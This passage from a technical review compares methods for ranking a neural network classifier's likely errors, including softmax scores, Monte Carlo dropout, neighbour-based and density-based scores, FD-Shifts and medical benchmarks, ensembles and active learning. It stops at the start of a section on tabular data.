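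Much of the fall in score from 98 per cent on MNIST to 71 per cent on CIFAR-10 comes from the number of errors. The CIFAR-10 networks were only about 69 per cent accurate, so even a perfect order would have scored about 85 per cent. After rescaling to account for this, the top softmax probability has an AUROC of about 0.99 on nominal MNIST, 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on IMDb. Distance-based surprise adequacy reaches only about 0.66 on CIFAR-10. The softmax scores rank errors less well on the harder tasks, but they still do better than the methods that measure distance to the training data.

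### Where Monte Carlo dropout won and lost

Monte Carlo dropout was the only other method that rivalled the softmax scores. It scored higher on corrupted MNIST, with 90.59 per cent against 87.27 to 88.61 for the softmax scores, and slightly higher on corrupted Fashion-MNIST. It scored lower on both nominal image sets with results. This pattern fits the idea that repeated passes reveal epistemic uncertainty, which matters more when inputs differ from the training data. But the gains were at most about three points, and ranking a test set took 221 to 392 seconds with dropout, compared with 1 to 3 seconds with a softmax score.

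On IMDb, dropout did far worse, with 60.38 per cent against 73.52 on the nominal reviews and 56.56 against 68.93 on the corrupted ones. Weiss and Tonella do not explain why. One possible cause is how they turned the 200 passes into a score.

The experiments used the variation ratio, the share of passes that disagree with the most common prediction. This measure ignores the probabilities behind the predictions. Suppose a model makes 200 passes on each of two reviews, and gives the first a positive probability of about 0.95 in every pass and the second about 0.60. Every pass predicts "positive" for both reviews, so both have a variation ratio of zero, although the second prediction is much less certain. The top probability distinguishes the two.

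With two classes and 200 passes, the variation ratio can take only 101 different values. If most reviews have a unanimous vote, most of the ranking is arbitrary. Dropout's APFD on the nominal reviews corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. By a rough calculation, if ties at zero were the only flaw in the ranking, about three quarters of the misclassified reviews would need a unanimous vote to lower AUROC that far. That is plausible for a network whose predictions barely change under dropout, but it is an inference, not a finding of the study. Ranking the same reviews by their average probability over the 200 passes would test it. If dropout then caught up, the vote count would be the problem, and the IMDb result would be weak evidence about dropout itself.

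### Retraining on the selected inputs

Feng and colleagues had also used DeepGini to choose training data. They added the tenth of a set of adversarial images that each method ranked highest to the training set, then measured accuracy on other adversarial images. DeepGini raised accuracy to 0.96 on average over eight networks, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the coverage methods. But they did not measure how much a random tenth would have helped.

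Weiss and Tonella added this comparison. They split each test set in two, selected inputs from one half for retraining, and measured accuracy on the other half. They selected 20 per cent of the inputs from the nominal sets and 10 per cent from the larger corrupted sets, which came to the same number of inputs. The table shows the results for the corrupted sets. The first row shows the gain from adding randomly chosen inputs, and the other rows show how much more each method gained than random selection. All gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

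| Selection method | MNIST | Fashion | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, compared with no retraining | 1.84 | 3.03 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| Top probability, compared with random | 0.90 | 1.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gini score | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Margin | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.22 | 1.53 | – | 0.35 |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

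Most of the benefit came from simply adding new data. Careful selection added at most 1.53 points over random choice, and on the nominal sets no method in the table gained more than 0.3 points. Distance-based surprise adequacy had been well behind the softmax scores at finding errors, but here it did about as well, with no significant difference. It was slightly ahead on IMDb with corruptions.

Surprise adequacy may have caught up because it favours inputs unlike the training data, and training on these can improve the network more than training on ambiguous inputs. But the differences are so small that randomness in training also strongly affects which method looks best.

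Some methods also did worse than random selection. One form of neuron coverage raised accuracy on corrupted Fashion-MNIST by about one point, while random selection raised it by three.

### Newer methods and the information they add

Since 2021, researchers have proposed many methods that they claim outperform softmax scores. These methods differ mainly in the extra information they use, such as similar inputs, training labels or a second model.

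TestRank (2021) trains a second model to predict which inputs the classifier gets wrong. According to *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025), TestRank uses the classifier's logits and information from a graph that links each input to its nearest neighbours. A graph neural network extracts features from those links, and a small classifier combines them with the logits to estimate the probability of error.

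*In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (2023) accepts that TestRank outperformed simple uncertainty scores, but objects that it requires training two extra networks. It proposes a lighter method, nearest neighbour smoothing (NNS), which mixes an input's softmax output with the average output of its nearest neighbours in the test set:

p = α · p(input) + (1 − α) · p(neighbours)

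Any softmax score can then take p as input. Suppose a two-class network outputs (0.95, 0.05) for an image, but its neighbours average (0.55, 0.45). With α = 0.5, the smoothed output is (0.75, 0.25), and the Gini score rises from 0.095 to 0.375. An image with a confident prediction thus gets higher priority if the network's predictions for similar images are uncertain. The method needs no labels, but it needs internal features in which similar images lie close together.

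DATIS also uses neighbours, but takes them from the labelled training set. It adds up the support for each class among the nearest training examples, giving closer examples more weight, and does not use the softmax probabilities. The score is the support for the best-supported other class divided by the support for the predicted class. If a network predicts "cat" for an image and most of the nearest training images are foxes, the score is high. A second stage removes redundant inputs from the selection.

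FAST (2024) uses the ordinary uncertainty scores, but first selects among the network's internal features to try to correct overconfident outputs. ATS (2022) increases variety by repeatedly picking the input whose output differs most from the outputs of those already picked.

There is little evidence that TestRank's added complexity makes it more effective. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in several ways and stopped labelling once 20 labels in a row had revealed no error. With either the Gini score or TestRank, they labelled 23.5 per cent of the images and found 79.0 per cent of the errors. With entropy or margin, they labelled about one percentage point more of the images and found slightly more errors. The experiment used one network and one dataset, so it shows only that TestRank's advantage is not universal.

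### The 2026 comparison

The broadest recent test, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared its own method, DuFP, with 23 others on six datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, house numbers from street photographs, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and two text datasets, AG News and DBpedia. Each dataset had an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial test set, for a total of 18 settings.

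DuFP uses the labelled training set to estimate how densely each class fills the region around an input, in the features just before the network's last layer. From these densities it computes ambiguity and atypicality. Ambiguity is high when another class fits the input nearly as well as the predicted class, or better. Atypicality is high when the predicted class has few training examples near the input. DuFP scales both to between 0 and 1 and usually weights ambiguity at 0.8 and atypicality at 0.2.

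The table gives each method's average APFD over the six datasets, in per cent. For DATIS, the value covers only the ranking stage, because the second stage does not produce a complete order.

| Method | Information beyond the softmax output | Ordinary | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | none | 85.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Gini score | none | 85.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Margin | none | 85.4 | 75.4 | 65.8 |
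| Entropy | none | 85.4 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| FAST | internal features | 83.5 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| NNS | outputs for similar test inputs | 84.4 | 75.1 | 68.1 |
| DATIS | labels of similar training inputs | 83.7 | 72.2 | 67.0 |
| ATS | outputs for inputs already picked | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| DuFP | class densities in the training set | 87.7 | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The softmax scores perform nearly identically on average, as they did for Weiss and Tonella. FAST, NNS, DATIS and ATS all do worse than the top softmax probability on ordinary and corrupted inputs. Li and colleagues remark that recent methods show no consistent advantage over the classical scores.

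FAST beat the top softmax probability in only four of the 18 settings. On the ImageNet subset, FAST scored 80.6 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the top probability, and took 47 minutes. Poor implementation is unlikely to explain these results, because Jialuo Chen, who is first author on the FAST paper, also co-wrote this comparison.

The neighbour-based methods are less stable than the softmax scores. DATIS had the best result on ordinary DBpedia texts, at 95.7 per cent against 90.7 for the top probability, but on house numbers it scored 81.8 against 88.7. NNS was within about one point of the top probability on most ordinary and corrupted sets. Its main gains were on adversarial images, at 6.7 points on Fashion-MNIST and 4.8 on CIFAR-10.

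DuFP is the only method in the table that beats the softmax scores throughout. Its lead over the top probability on ordinary inputs ranges from 0.5 points on the ImageNet subset to 4.9 on DBpedia. On Fashion-MNIST, where the lead is 3.8 points, AUROC rises from about 0.86 to 0.91, which is a useful improvement for a team that already has the training data. Ranking took 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes on DBpedia, but much of that time was spent extracting training features, which a team needs to do only once.

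Li and colleagues designed DuFP themselves, which is one reason to wait for a replication before relying on these gains. The methods DuFP beats had also looked better than softmax scores when their own designers tested them. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, but always on the same existing network for each dataset, so the results do not show how much the lead would vary between training runs. For the ImageNet subset, they also changed the weight on atypicality from 0.2 to 0.01 after checking on held-out data. A team with many classes and few examples of each would need a similar adjustment.

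The adversarial results complicate the argument that such inputs favour softmax scores. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, the top probability scored only 50 to 52 per cent, about the same as a random order. The choice of attacks probably explains this. Li and colleagues included attacks that keep changing the image after the prediction has become wrong, until the network is confident in the wrong class. Because softmax scores look useless on these attacks but too good on attacks that stop at the first error, adversarial inputs are a poor guide to how a score will rank ordinary errors.

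### Fine-tuned models and small budgets

APFD measures the quality of the whole order, but a team may only be able to label the first few per cent. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore use test relative coverage, which is the number of errors found within the labelling budget divided by the largest number that any selection of that size could contain. If a team labels 100 inputs and finds 80 errors, coverage is 0.80, provided the test set contains at least 100 errors.

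Their method, MetaSel, is for fine-tuned networks, meaning networks trained further on a small dataset from a new setting. It needs the original network as well as the fine-tuned one. A small neural network learns from labelled examples to predict the fine-tuned network's errors. It uses both networks' logits, the differences between those logits, whether the two predictions agree, and a score for how well the input fits each network's training data. The idea is that fine-tuning moves the boundaries between classes, so inputs on which the two networks disagree probably lie near a boundary that moved.

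Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested MetaSel on 68 networks they had fine-tuned for corrupted versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the 23 networks fine-tuned for medium corruption, MetaSel improved on the best of ten other methods by an average of 28 to 33 per cent when selecting 1 to 10 per cent of the test set.

These percentages are shares of the remaining gap to a perfect score, not percentage points, so the same percentage is a smaller absolute gain when the other method is already good. If the best other method has a coverage of 0.90 and MetaSel reaches 0.93, the improvement is 30 per cent, because 0.03 is 30 per cent of the remaining 0.10. If the other method has a coverage of 0.60, a 30 per cent improvement takes MetaSel to 0.72.

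For each of the 23 networks in the experiment, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues list the best method after MetaSel at four budgets, 92 cases in all. A method that combines a softmax score with the number of networks in an ensemble that disagree with the prediction came second in 43 cases, DATIS in 27, and NNS in 15. A softmax score alone came second in only six, all on MNIST. For fine-tuned networks and small budgets, methods that use extra information therefore seem to do better than softmax scores alone, although Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe DATIS and NNS as comparable to softmax scores overall.

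MetaSel takes a moderate amount of computing time. On CIFAR-100 with a very deep network, it took about 15 minutes to train and 278 seconds to rank the test set, compared with 26 seconds to rank it by top probability. The ensemble-based runner-up took about 130 minutes to train and 382 seconds to rank the set. MetaSel also requires the original network and some of that network's labelled test data, which is a bigger restriction because a team that downloads a fine-tuned model may not have them.

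### Networks of poor quality

Another objection is that a poor model gives unreliable uncertainty scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise it in *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization*, which covers networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They argue that a poor model will be uncertain about many nodes it classifies correctly, and that labelling these nodes wastes the labelling budget.

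They illustrate this with a small graph and a budget of three labels. Ranking by softmax entropy finds one misclassified node. Multiplying that entropy by the entropy of a separate classifier, which sees only the node's own features, finds a second. Averaging each node's entropy with its neighbours' finds the same second node. Their full method, GraphRank, uses a trained ranker to combine such information and selects nodes to label in rounds, so that each round's labels improve the next ranking.

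The image experiments give the objection only limited support. The CIFAR-10 networks that Weiss and Tonella trained were wrong on almost a third of the images, and the softmax scores still beat surprise adequacy and coverage by a wide margin. Shen and colleagues compared three versions of one network, with accuracies of about 70, 79 and 88 per cent, and the share of labels that revealed an error stayed between 40 and 44 per cent. That share should have risen for the weakest network, which had more errors to find, but labelling also stopped much later for that network, after 65 per cent of the images. Graphs may be a special case because their links give information about each node that images lack.

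### Many errors, few distinct faults

APFD counts every misclassified input as a separate fault, but many misclassifications can have the same cause, just as a hundred failing software tests can come from one faulty line. For example, a digit classifier trained without crossed sevens may misclassify hundreds of them. A ranking that puts them all first has a high APFD but reveals only one weakness.

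Suppose a team can label ten inputs. One method finds ten errors, all on crossed sevens, and another finds six errors with four different causes. The first method scores higher on both APFD and test relative coverage, but the second may be more useful to an engineer who wants to know what is wrong with the model.

Softmax scores are prone to this problem because a network usually gives near-duplicates almost the same probabilities, so they rank side by side. But any method that scores each input on its own has the same problem, including Monte Carlo dropout and DuFP. The problem is therefore an objection to ranking inputs by their chance of error, but not a reason to estimate that chance with a method that needs more compute.

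Methods that aim for variety find fewer errors. ATS scored 12 points below the top probability on ordinary inputs in the 2026 comparison. Shen and colleagues tested DeepGD, which combines the Gini score with a measure of how different the selected inputs are. DeepGD found 43.5 per cent of the errors with 12.0 per cent of the images labelled, while the Gini score alone found 54.7 per cent with 13.3 per cent labelled. That is about 43 errors per 100 labels for DeepGD and 49 for the Gini score.

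The loss would be worth accepting if the errors had a larger number of distinct causes, but these experiments cannot show whether they do. That would require grouping the errors by cause and counting the groups that each method reveals. Weiss and Tonella leave diversity to future work, and neither Shen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a count.

How much this matters depends on what the team will use the ranking for. If a system rejects uncertain inputs, rejecting ten crossed sevens avoids ten errors, and it doesn't matter that they share a cause. A team looking for causes can rank inputs by top probability, shortlist the most uncertain ones, and remove near-duplicates before labelling, much as the second stage of DATIS does. Comparing inputs with each other takes more compute than scoring them, but this way it is done only for the shortlist.

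## Benchmarks on detecting a classifier's errors

Machine-learning researchers work on the same ranking problem as software testers, but mostly for systems already in use. These systems need to reject or refer their wrong predictions. The researchers call the task misclassification detection, selective classification or failure detection. Many of the methods they compare change the classifier as well as the score, so a method can seem better at finding errors when its classifier just makes fewer of them.

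### The first baselines

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established the top probability as the baseline for comparing other methods. They trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech, split each test set into correct and incorrect predictions, and measured how well the top probability separated the two groups. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

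| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average top probability on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7 | 97 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0 | 93 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7 | 87 | 66 |
| IMDb film reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3 | 89 | 53 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7 | 96 | 71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 69 |

The last column shows how overconfident these networks were. The digit classifier had an average top probability of 0.86 on its errors, and 0.91 on images of random noise. Its AUROC was still 97 per cent because nearly all its correct predictions had even higher probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried adding a module that reconstructs the input and scores the reconstruction's quality. It beat the top probability on only some tasks.

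*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared the top probability with Monte Carlo dropout for rejecting inputs. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60 per cent coverage, the error rate was 10 per cent with the top probability and more than 20 per cent with dropout.

The choice of dropout score may explain part of this difference. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the variance of the top class's probability across the passes. If a network gives that class a probability of 0.55 in every pass, the variance is zero, so the prediction ranks as certain despite its low probability. The variation ratio that Weiss and Tonella used has the same weakness.

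Geifman and El-Yaniv also worked out how to choose a rejection threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate. The method sorts labelled held-out examples by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each threshold, it counts the accepted examples, m, and the errors among them, r, and solves this equation for b:

Σⱼ₌₀ʳ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ/k

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and k is the number of thresholds the search tries. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing r or fewer errors would be only δ/k, so b is used as an upper bound. With δ = 0.001 and 5,000 labelled examples, the search tries 13 thresholds. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1 per cent, it needs at least 943 accepted examples, even if the classifier labels all of them correctly.

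The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 6.5 per cent of all test images. With a guaranteed maximum error rate of 1 per cent, it accepted 78.6 per cent of the images and was wrong on 0.92 per cent of those. Harder tasks required more rejections, even with higher maximums. A ResNet-50 accepted 49 per cent of ImageNet images with a maximum of 5 per cent, and the CIFAR-100 network accepted only 21 per cent of images with a maximum of 2 per cent. The guarantee holds for any score if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, but a better score increases the share of images accepted.

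### FD-Shifts

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that four research fields were pursuing the same goal with separate baselines and metrics. Besides misclassification detection and selective classification, these were the detection of new-class inputs and the broader study of predictive uncertainty. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, compares methods from all four:

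- The softmax scores are top probability and entropy.
- Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes gives the top probability and entropy of the averaged output, the expected entropy and the mutual information.
- The maximum logit is the largest raw class score, before the softmax.
- ConfidNet is a second network that predicts the probability the classifier gives to the true class.
- DeepGamblers adds an output for holding back, and trains the classifier like a gambler who can keep part of the stake in reserve.
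- A method by DeVries and Taylor trains a confidence output alongside the class probabilities.
- Mahalanobis distance uses the features of a vision transformer, a network type that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The six datasets were iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras), CAMELYON (microscope images of lymph node tissue), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers. Jaeger and colleagues used the standard test sets and three kinds of distribution shift. Corruptions, such as blur, came in 15 types and five strengths. Sub-class shifts kept the same classes but used different kinds of examples, such as apes of a breed missing from the training data. New-class shifts used inputs that belonged to none of the classes in the training data.

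The benchmark uses AURC instead of AUROC because several methods change the classifier. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs and its score has an AUROC of 0.80. A new method retrains it and adds 10 errors, all on the inputs ranked most uncertain. If the rest of the order stays the same, AUROC rises to about 0.90 because half the errors are now easy to find. But the classifier makes twice as many errors, and its AURC gets worse.

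The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a convolutional network, and lower is better. In the last column, the new-class inputs come from TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, and only these inputs count as errors.

| Score | iWildCam | iWildCam, sub-class shift | CAMELYON | CAMELYON, sub-class shift | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
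| Top probability | 62.3 | 69.5 | 10.1 | 143 | 70.2 | 93.0 | 321 |
| Top probability, dropout average | 52.6 | 65.9 | 6.93 | 151 | 67.0 | 81.4 | 318 |
| Mutual information | 53.5 | 71.0 | 7.40 | 164 | 76.9 | 88.2 | 302 |
| Maximum logit | 90.2 | 87.8 | 10.1 | 143 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 270 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 5.04 | 132 | 72.7 | 88.8 | 285 |
| DeepGamblers, reserve output | 101 | 88.8 | 4.08 | 218 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 291 |
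| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 100 | 33.8 | 282 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 338 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. They tested many datasets because a method's relative performance can change from one to another. ConfidNet, for example, performed much like the top softmax probability on CIFAR-100, but its AURC (lower is better) was more than twice that of the top probability on iWildCam.

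There were exceptions. On CAMELYON's standard test set, the DeepGamblers reserve output and ConfidNet both beat the softmax baselines. Under the sub-class shift, ConfidNet still did slightly better than the baselines, but the reserve output did much worse. Results on this dataset varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of the usual five. For CIFAR-100 with new-class inputs from TinyImageNet, the maximum logit did best, perhaps because the softmax discards the overall size of the logits.

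### What counted as a softmax baseline

When Jaeger and colleagues concluded that nothing beats a softmax baseline, they counted the top probability after averaging 50 dropout passes as one such baseline, so their conclusion is not a case for using a single forward pass. With the convolutional network, averaging lowered AURC on all six standard test sets, by between 2 per cent (house numbers) and 31 per cent (CAMELYON). Repeated passes therefore often helped, but replacing the top probability with another kind of score rarely did.

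Some of this improvement came from better predictions, since Jaeger and colleagues report that dropout raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both datasets, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC for detecting its own errors, but the dropout average had the lower AURC because it made fewer errors.

Averaging was less reliable with the vision transformer. It lowered AURC on five of the six standard test sets but raised it under every sub-class shift. AURC rose from 62.5 to 304 on CAMELYON and from 70.6 to 145 on iWildCam. Teams that expect their inputs to change have reason to test dropout on shifted data before using it.

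Entropy was not consistently better than the top probability. The two were nearly equal on iWildCam, at 62.7 and 62.3. On CIFAR-100, entropy was worse on ordinary images (77.0 against 70.2) but better at detecting the new classes from TinyImageNet (289 against 321).

The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty did not predict which score would work better on which inputs. If mutual information measures what the model has not learned, it should do best on shifted inputs, and expected entropy on ordinary ones. Expected entropy was generally ahead on the standard test sets, but it also beat mutual information on iWildCam, both under the sub-class shift (67.6 to 71.0) and on new classes (175 to 218). *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) similarly found that, for ensembles on ImageNet-scale data, averaging the members' entropies consistently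 improved the detection of new-class inputs, but scores based on the members' disagreement did not reliably improve it further.

### Networks trained to reject

DeepGamblers trains the classifier together with a reserve output designed for rejection, so the reserve output and the top probability can be compared after the same kind of training. The top probability, averaged over dropout passes, had the lower AURC on five of the six standard test sets. On CIFAR-100 it scored 66.3, compared with 89.8 for the reserve output. Dropout alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because averaging improved the ordinary network only from 70.2 to 67.0. The top probability of the DeepGamblers network was also the best of all the scores for the convolutional network on three of the six sets. The training apparently improved the classifier, even though the reserve output was worse than the top probability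 at detecting its errors.

Experiments with other networks of this type, which have either a separate rejection head or an extra class for abstaining, gave the same result. Rejecting inputs by the classifier's own scores worked better than using either of these outputs, at every coverage and on every dataset, with no extra computation. A team with such a network can therefore keep the training method and ignore the rejection output.

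*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* criticizes softmax scores for depending on the scale of the logits. Suppose one input has two plausible classes with logits of 3 and 2, and another has three with logits of 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69. If all logits double, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.91, so the order reverses although no prediction has changed. The paper proposes using margins between raw logits instead, because rescaling all logits by the same factor does not change the order of the margins. The maximum logit, tested in FD-Shifts, also avoids the softmax but is not a margin, so its poor results on iWildCam and CIFAR-100 are not evidence against using margins.

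### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including tissue samples, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. All test images were of the kind the network was trained for. Besides the top probability, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet and ensembles, the paper tested several methods absent from FD-Shifts, including SWAG and TrustScore. SWAG uses the weights a network passes through during training to estimate a distribution over weights, then samples several networks from that distribution. TrustScore compares an input's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest training example of any other class.

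DOCTOR, one of the nine, divides the Gini score by one minus the Gini score. This fraction rises whenever the Gini score rises, so both rank inputs in the same order.

None of the methods consistently beat the plain softmax output. Bernhardt and colleagues found the same when they repeated the tests of the less computationally demanding methods on two other network designs. TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features.

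Bernhardt and colleagues trained every network with dropout and left it on at test time only for the Monte Carlo score. Training with dropout can itself change how well a network ranks its errors, so some earlier comparisons were unfair because they had trained the softmax baseline without it.

For the chest X-rays and retinal photographs, they set the decision threshold to give 20 per cent false positives on validation data, instead of 0.5. They then scored each prediction by the probability of the predicted class, which is not always the highest probability. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a scan with a 0.3 probability of disease is classified as diseased with a confidence of 0.3. If the probabilities are right, this is still the chance that the prediction is correct. They left out entropy for these two tasks because it is the same for probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

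Bernhardt and colleagues preferred AUROC to risk-coverage curves because they wanted to isolate the quality of the score from the accuracy of the classifier. FD-Shifts made the opposite choice. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is more useful for choosing a complete system, and AUROC for judging whether a score finds a given classifier's errors. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a higher AUROC does not always mean higher accuracy on the accepted inputs.

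The softmax baseline was strong only relative to the other scores. AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, the scores still missed a very large share of errors on most datasets. A hospital that relied on any of these scores would miss many wrong diagnoses.

### How much of an ensemble's gain is accuracy

Bernhardt and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks on all six datasets. On abdominal scans, for example, accuracy rose from 90.2 to 92.1 per cent. But the ensembles were not consistently better at ranking their errors.

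Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, give enough figures to separate the two effects on ImageNet. They report AURC and also AUGRC, the metric proposed by Traub and colleagues, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs. AUGRC depends only on the error rate e and AUROC:

AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

This holds because an error counts at every step after the system accepts it, so it contributes the share of inputs ranked as more uncertain. The classifier labels a randomly chosen input correctly with probability 1 − e, and such an input ranks as more uncertain than the error with probability 1 − AUROC. The classifier mislabels the input with probability e, in which case the input ranks as more uncertain half the time. Summing the two cases and multiplying by the error rate e gives the formula.

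The table gives results for a vision transformer as percentages, with AUROC calculated from the formula. A packed ensemble divides one network into several smaller ones. MIMO trains several subnetworks within one network and uses a single forward pass.

| Method | Accuracy | AURC | AUGRC | AUROC, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 5.00 | 3.89 | 87.0 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.19 | 4.44 | 3.46 | 87.2 |
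| Packed ensemble | 79.23 | 5.48 | 4.26 | 87.2 |
| MIMO | 80.59 | 4.84 | 3.80 | 87.7 |

The deep ensemble has the best AURC and AUGRC, but it ranks errors only slightly better than the single network. If the ensemble kept its accuracy but had the single network's AUROC, its AUGRC would be 3.48. Higher accuracy therefore explains roughly nine tenths of the ensemble's improvement in AUGRC. MIMO ranks errors best, although it is slightly less accurate than the single network.

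The ensemble still benefits users, whatever the cause of the gain. At 80 per cent coverage, it lowers the error rate on accepted images from 9.81 to 8.54 per cent. But a more accurate single network might bring the same benefit with less computation.

Ranking accounts for a larger share of the gain in segmentation, where the network classifies every pixel. On street scenes, Lafage and colleagues report that an ensemble of four networks lowered AUGRC from 0.69 to 0.56 and raised pixel accuracy from 93.6 to 94.3 per cent. By the same calculation, AUROC rose from about 0.92 to 0.93, and accuracy explains around 70 per cent of the fall in AUGRC. Monte Carlo dropout was worse than the single network on both accuracy and AUGRC.

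Ranking can also improve without a gain in accuracy. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared deep ensembles for medical segmentation with cross-validation ensembles, in which each network is trained with a different part of the training data left out. Segmentation quality was nearly the same, but the deep ensembles had a lower AURC, so they were better at ranking their poor segmentations as more uncertain than their good ones. The cross-validation ensembles more closely matched disagreement between human experts on two datasets. Under distribution shift, the differences were generally small.

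These results qualify an early finding in favour of ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured accuracy on predictions above fixed confidence thresholds and found that deep ensembles did much better than Monte Carlo dropout, which had low accuracy even at high thresholds. But a fixed threshold tests calibration as well as ranking, because an overconfident model has more predictions above 0.9 even if it ranks them perfectly.

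### Recent comparisons

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They rejected a growing share of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve, averaged over three runs. They describe the single network as highly competitive.

The methods that beat the single network included some that represent uncertainty as a distribution over possible predictions and others that use credal sets, which are sets of plausible probability distributions. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the construction of the underlying ensemble matters more than the choice between these representations. The area under the accuracy curve also rises when predictions improve, so the comparison does not show how much these methods improved the ranking. Evidential methods, which train one network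 to output a distribution over class probabilities, were consistently worse than the single network.

Deep ensembles and several other methods, however, clearly beat the single network at detecting images very unlike the training data. A method can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs but add little for finding errors on familiar ones.

A specialised score can also be useful when a system should abstain for reasons other than likely error. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) simulated videos of tiny membrane sacs that may be joined by a hidden neck. It trains one model of how joined sacs move and another for separate sacs, and its score is the difference in how well the two predict the next frame. At 80 per cent coverage, this score gave an error rate of 3.80 per cent, against 3.82 for a deep ensemble. But the share of rejected videos that the simulator had marked as too ambiguous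 to decide was 4.03 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. A guess on such a video can be right by chance, so rejecting it does not always prevent an error, but a scientist may still prefer that the system give no answer.

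## Experiments on choosing data to label

When Weiss and Tonella retrained their networks on uncertain inputs, careful selection gained at most 1.53 percentage points over random choice. They selected inputs only once. Active learning repeats the selection, so each round can use the labels from earlier rounds. It works as a loop:

1. People label a small random sample, the starting set.
2. A network trains on the labelled data.
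3. The network's output gives every input in the unlabelled pool a score.
4. People label the batch of inputs with the highest uncertainty, and these move from the pool to the training set.
5. The network trains again, and the loop returns to step 3 until the labelling budget runs out.

The network can misclassify other inputs besides ambiguous digits and still learn little from them. If someone mislabels a clear 4 as a 9, the network learns something false, and a second photograph of an object already in the batch adds almost nothing to the first. An input that the network only just classifies correctly can also be worth labelling.

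### Uncertainty sampling and BALD

Uncertainty sampling chooses the inputs with the least certain predictions for labeling. David Lewis and William Gale described its simplest form, which ranks inputs by top probability, in a 1994 paper on training text classifiers. Margin sampling ranks inputs by the gap between the top two softmax probabilities, and entropy sampling ranks them by softmax entropy.

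The argument for labelling the most uncertain inputs is that labels near the boundary between two classes give the most information about where the boundary lies. Suppose a blood measurement separates 1,000 patients perfectly into healthy and ill at some unknown cut-off. Testing the patient in the middle of the uncertain range for the illness halves that range, so about ten tests find the cut-off. Ten tests on randomly chosen patients would leave about 180 patients undiagnosed on average if the cut-off is near the middle.

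BALD, the method of Houlsby and colleagues, selects inputs by mutual information to avoid labeling those that are merely ambiguous, such as illegible digits. The argument is sound if the estimate of mutual information is good, but the estimate usually comes from dropout passes through a network trained on very few labels.

### Tabular data

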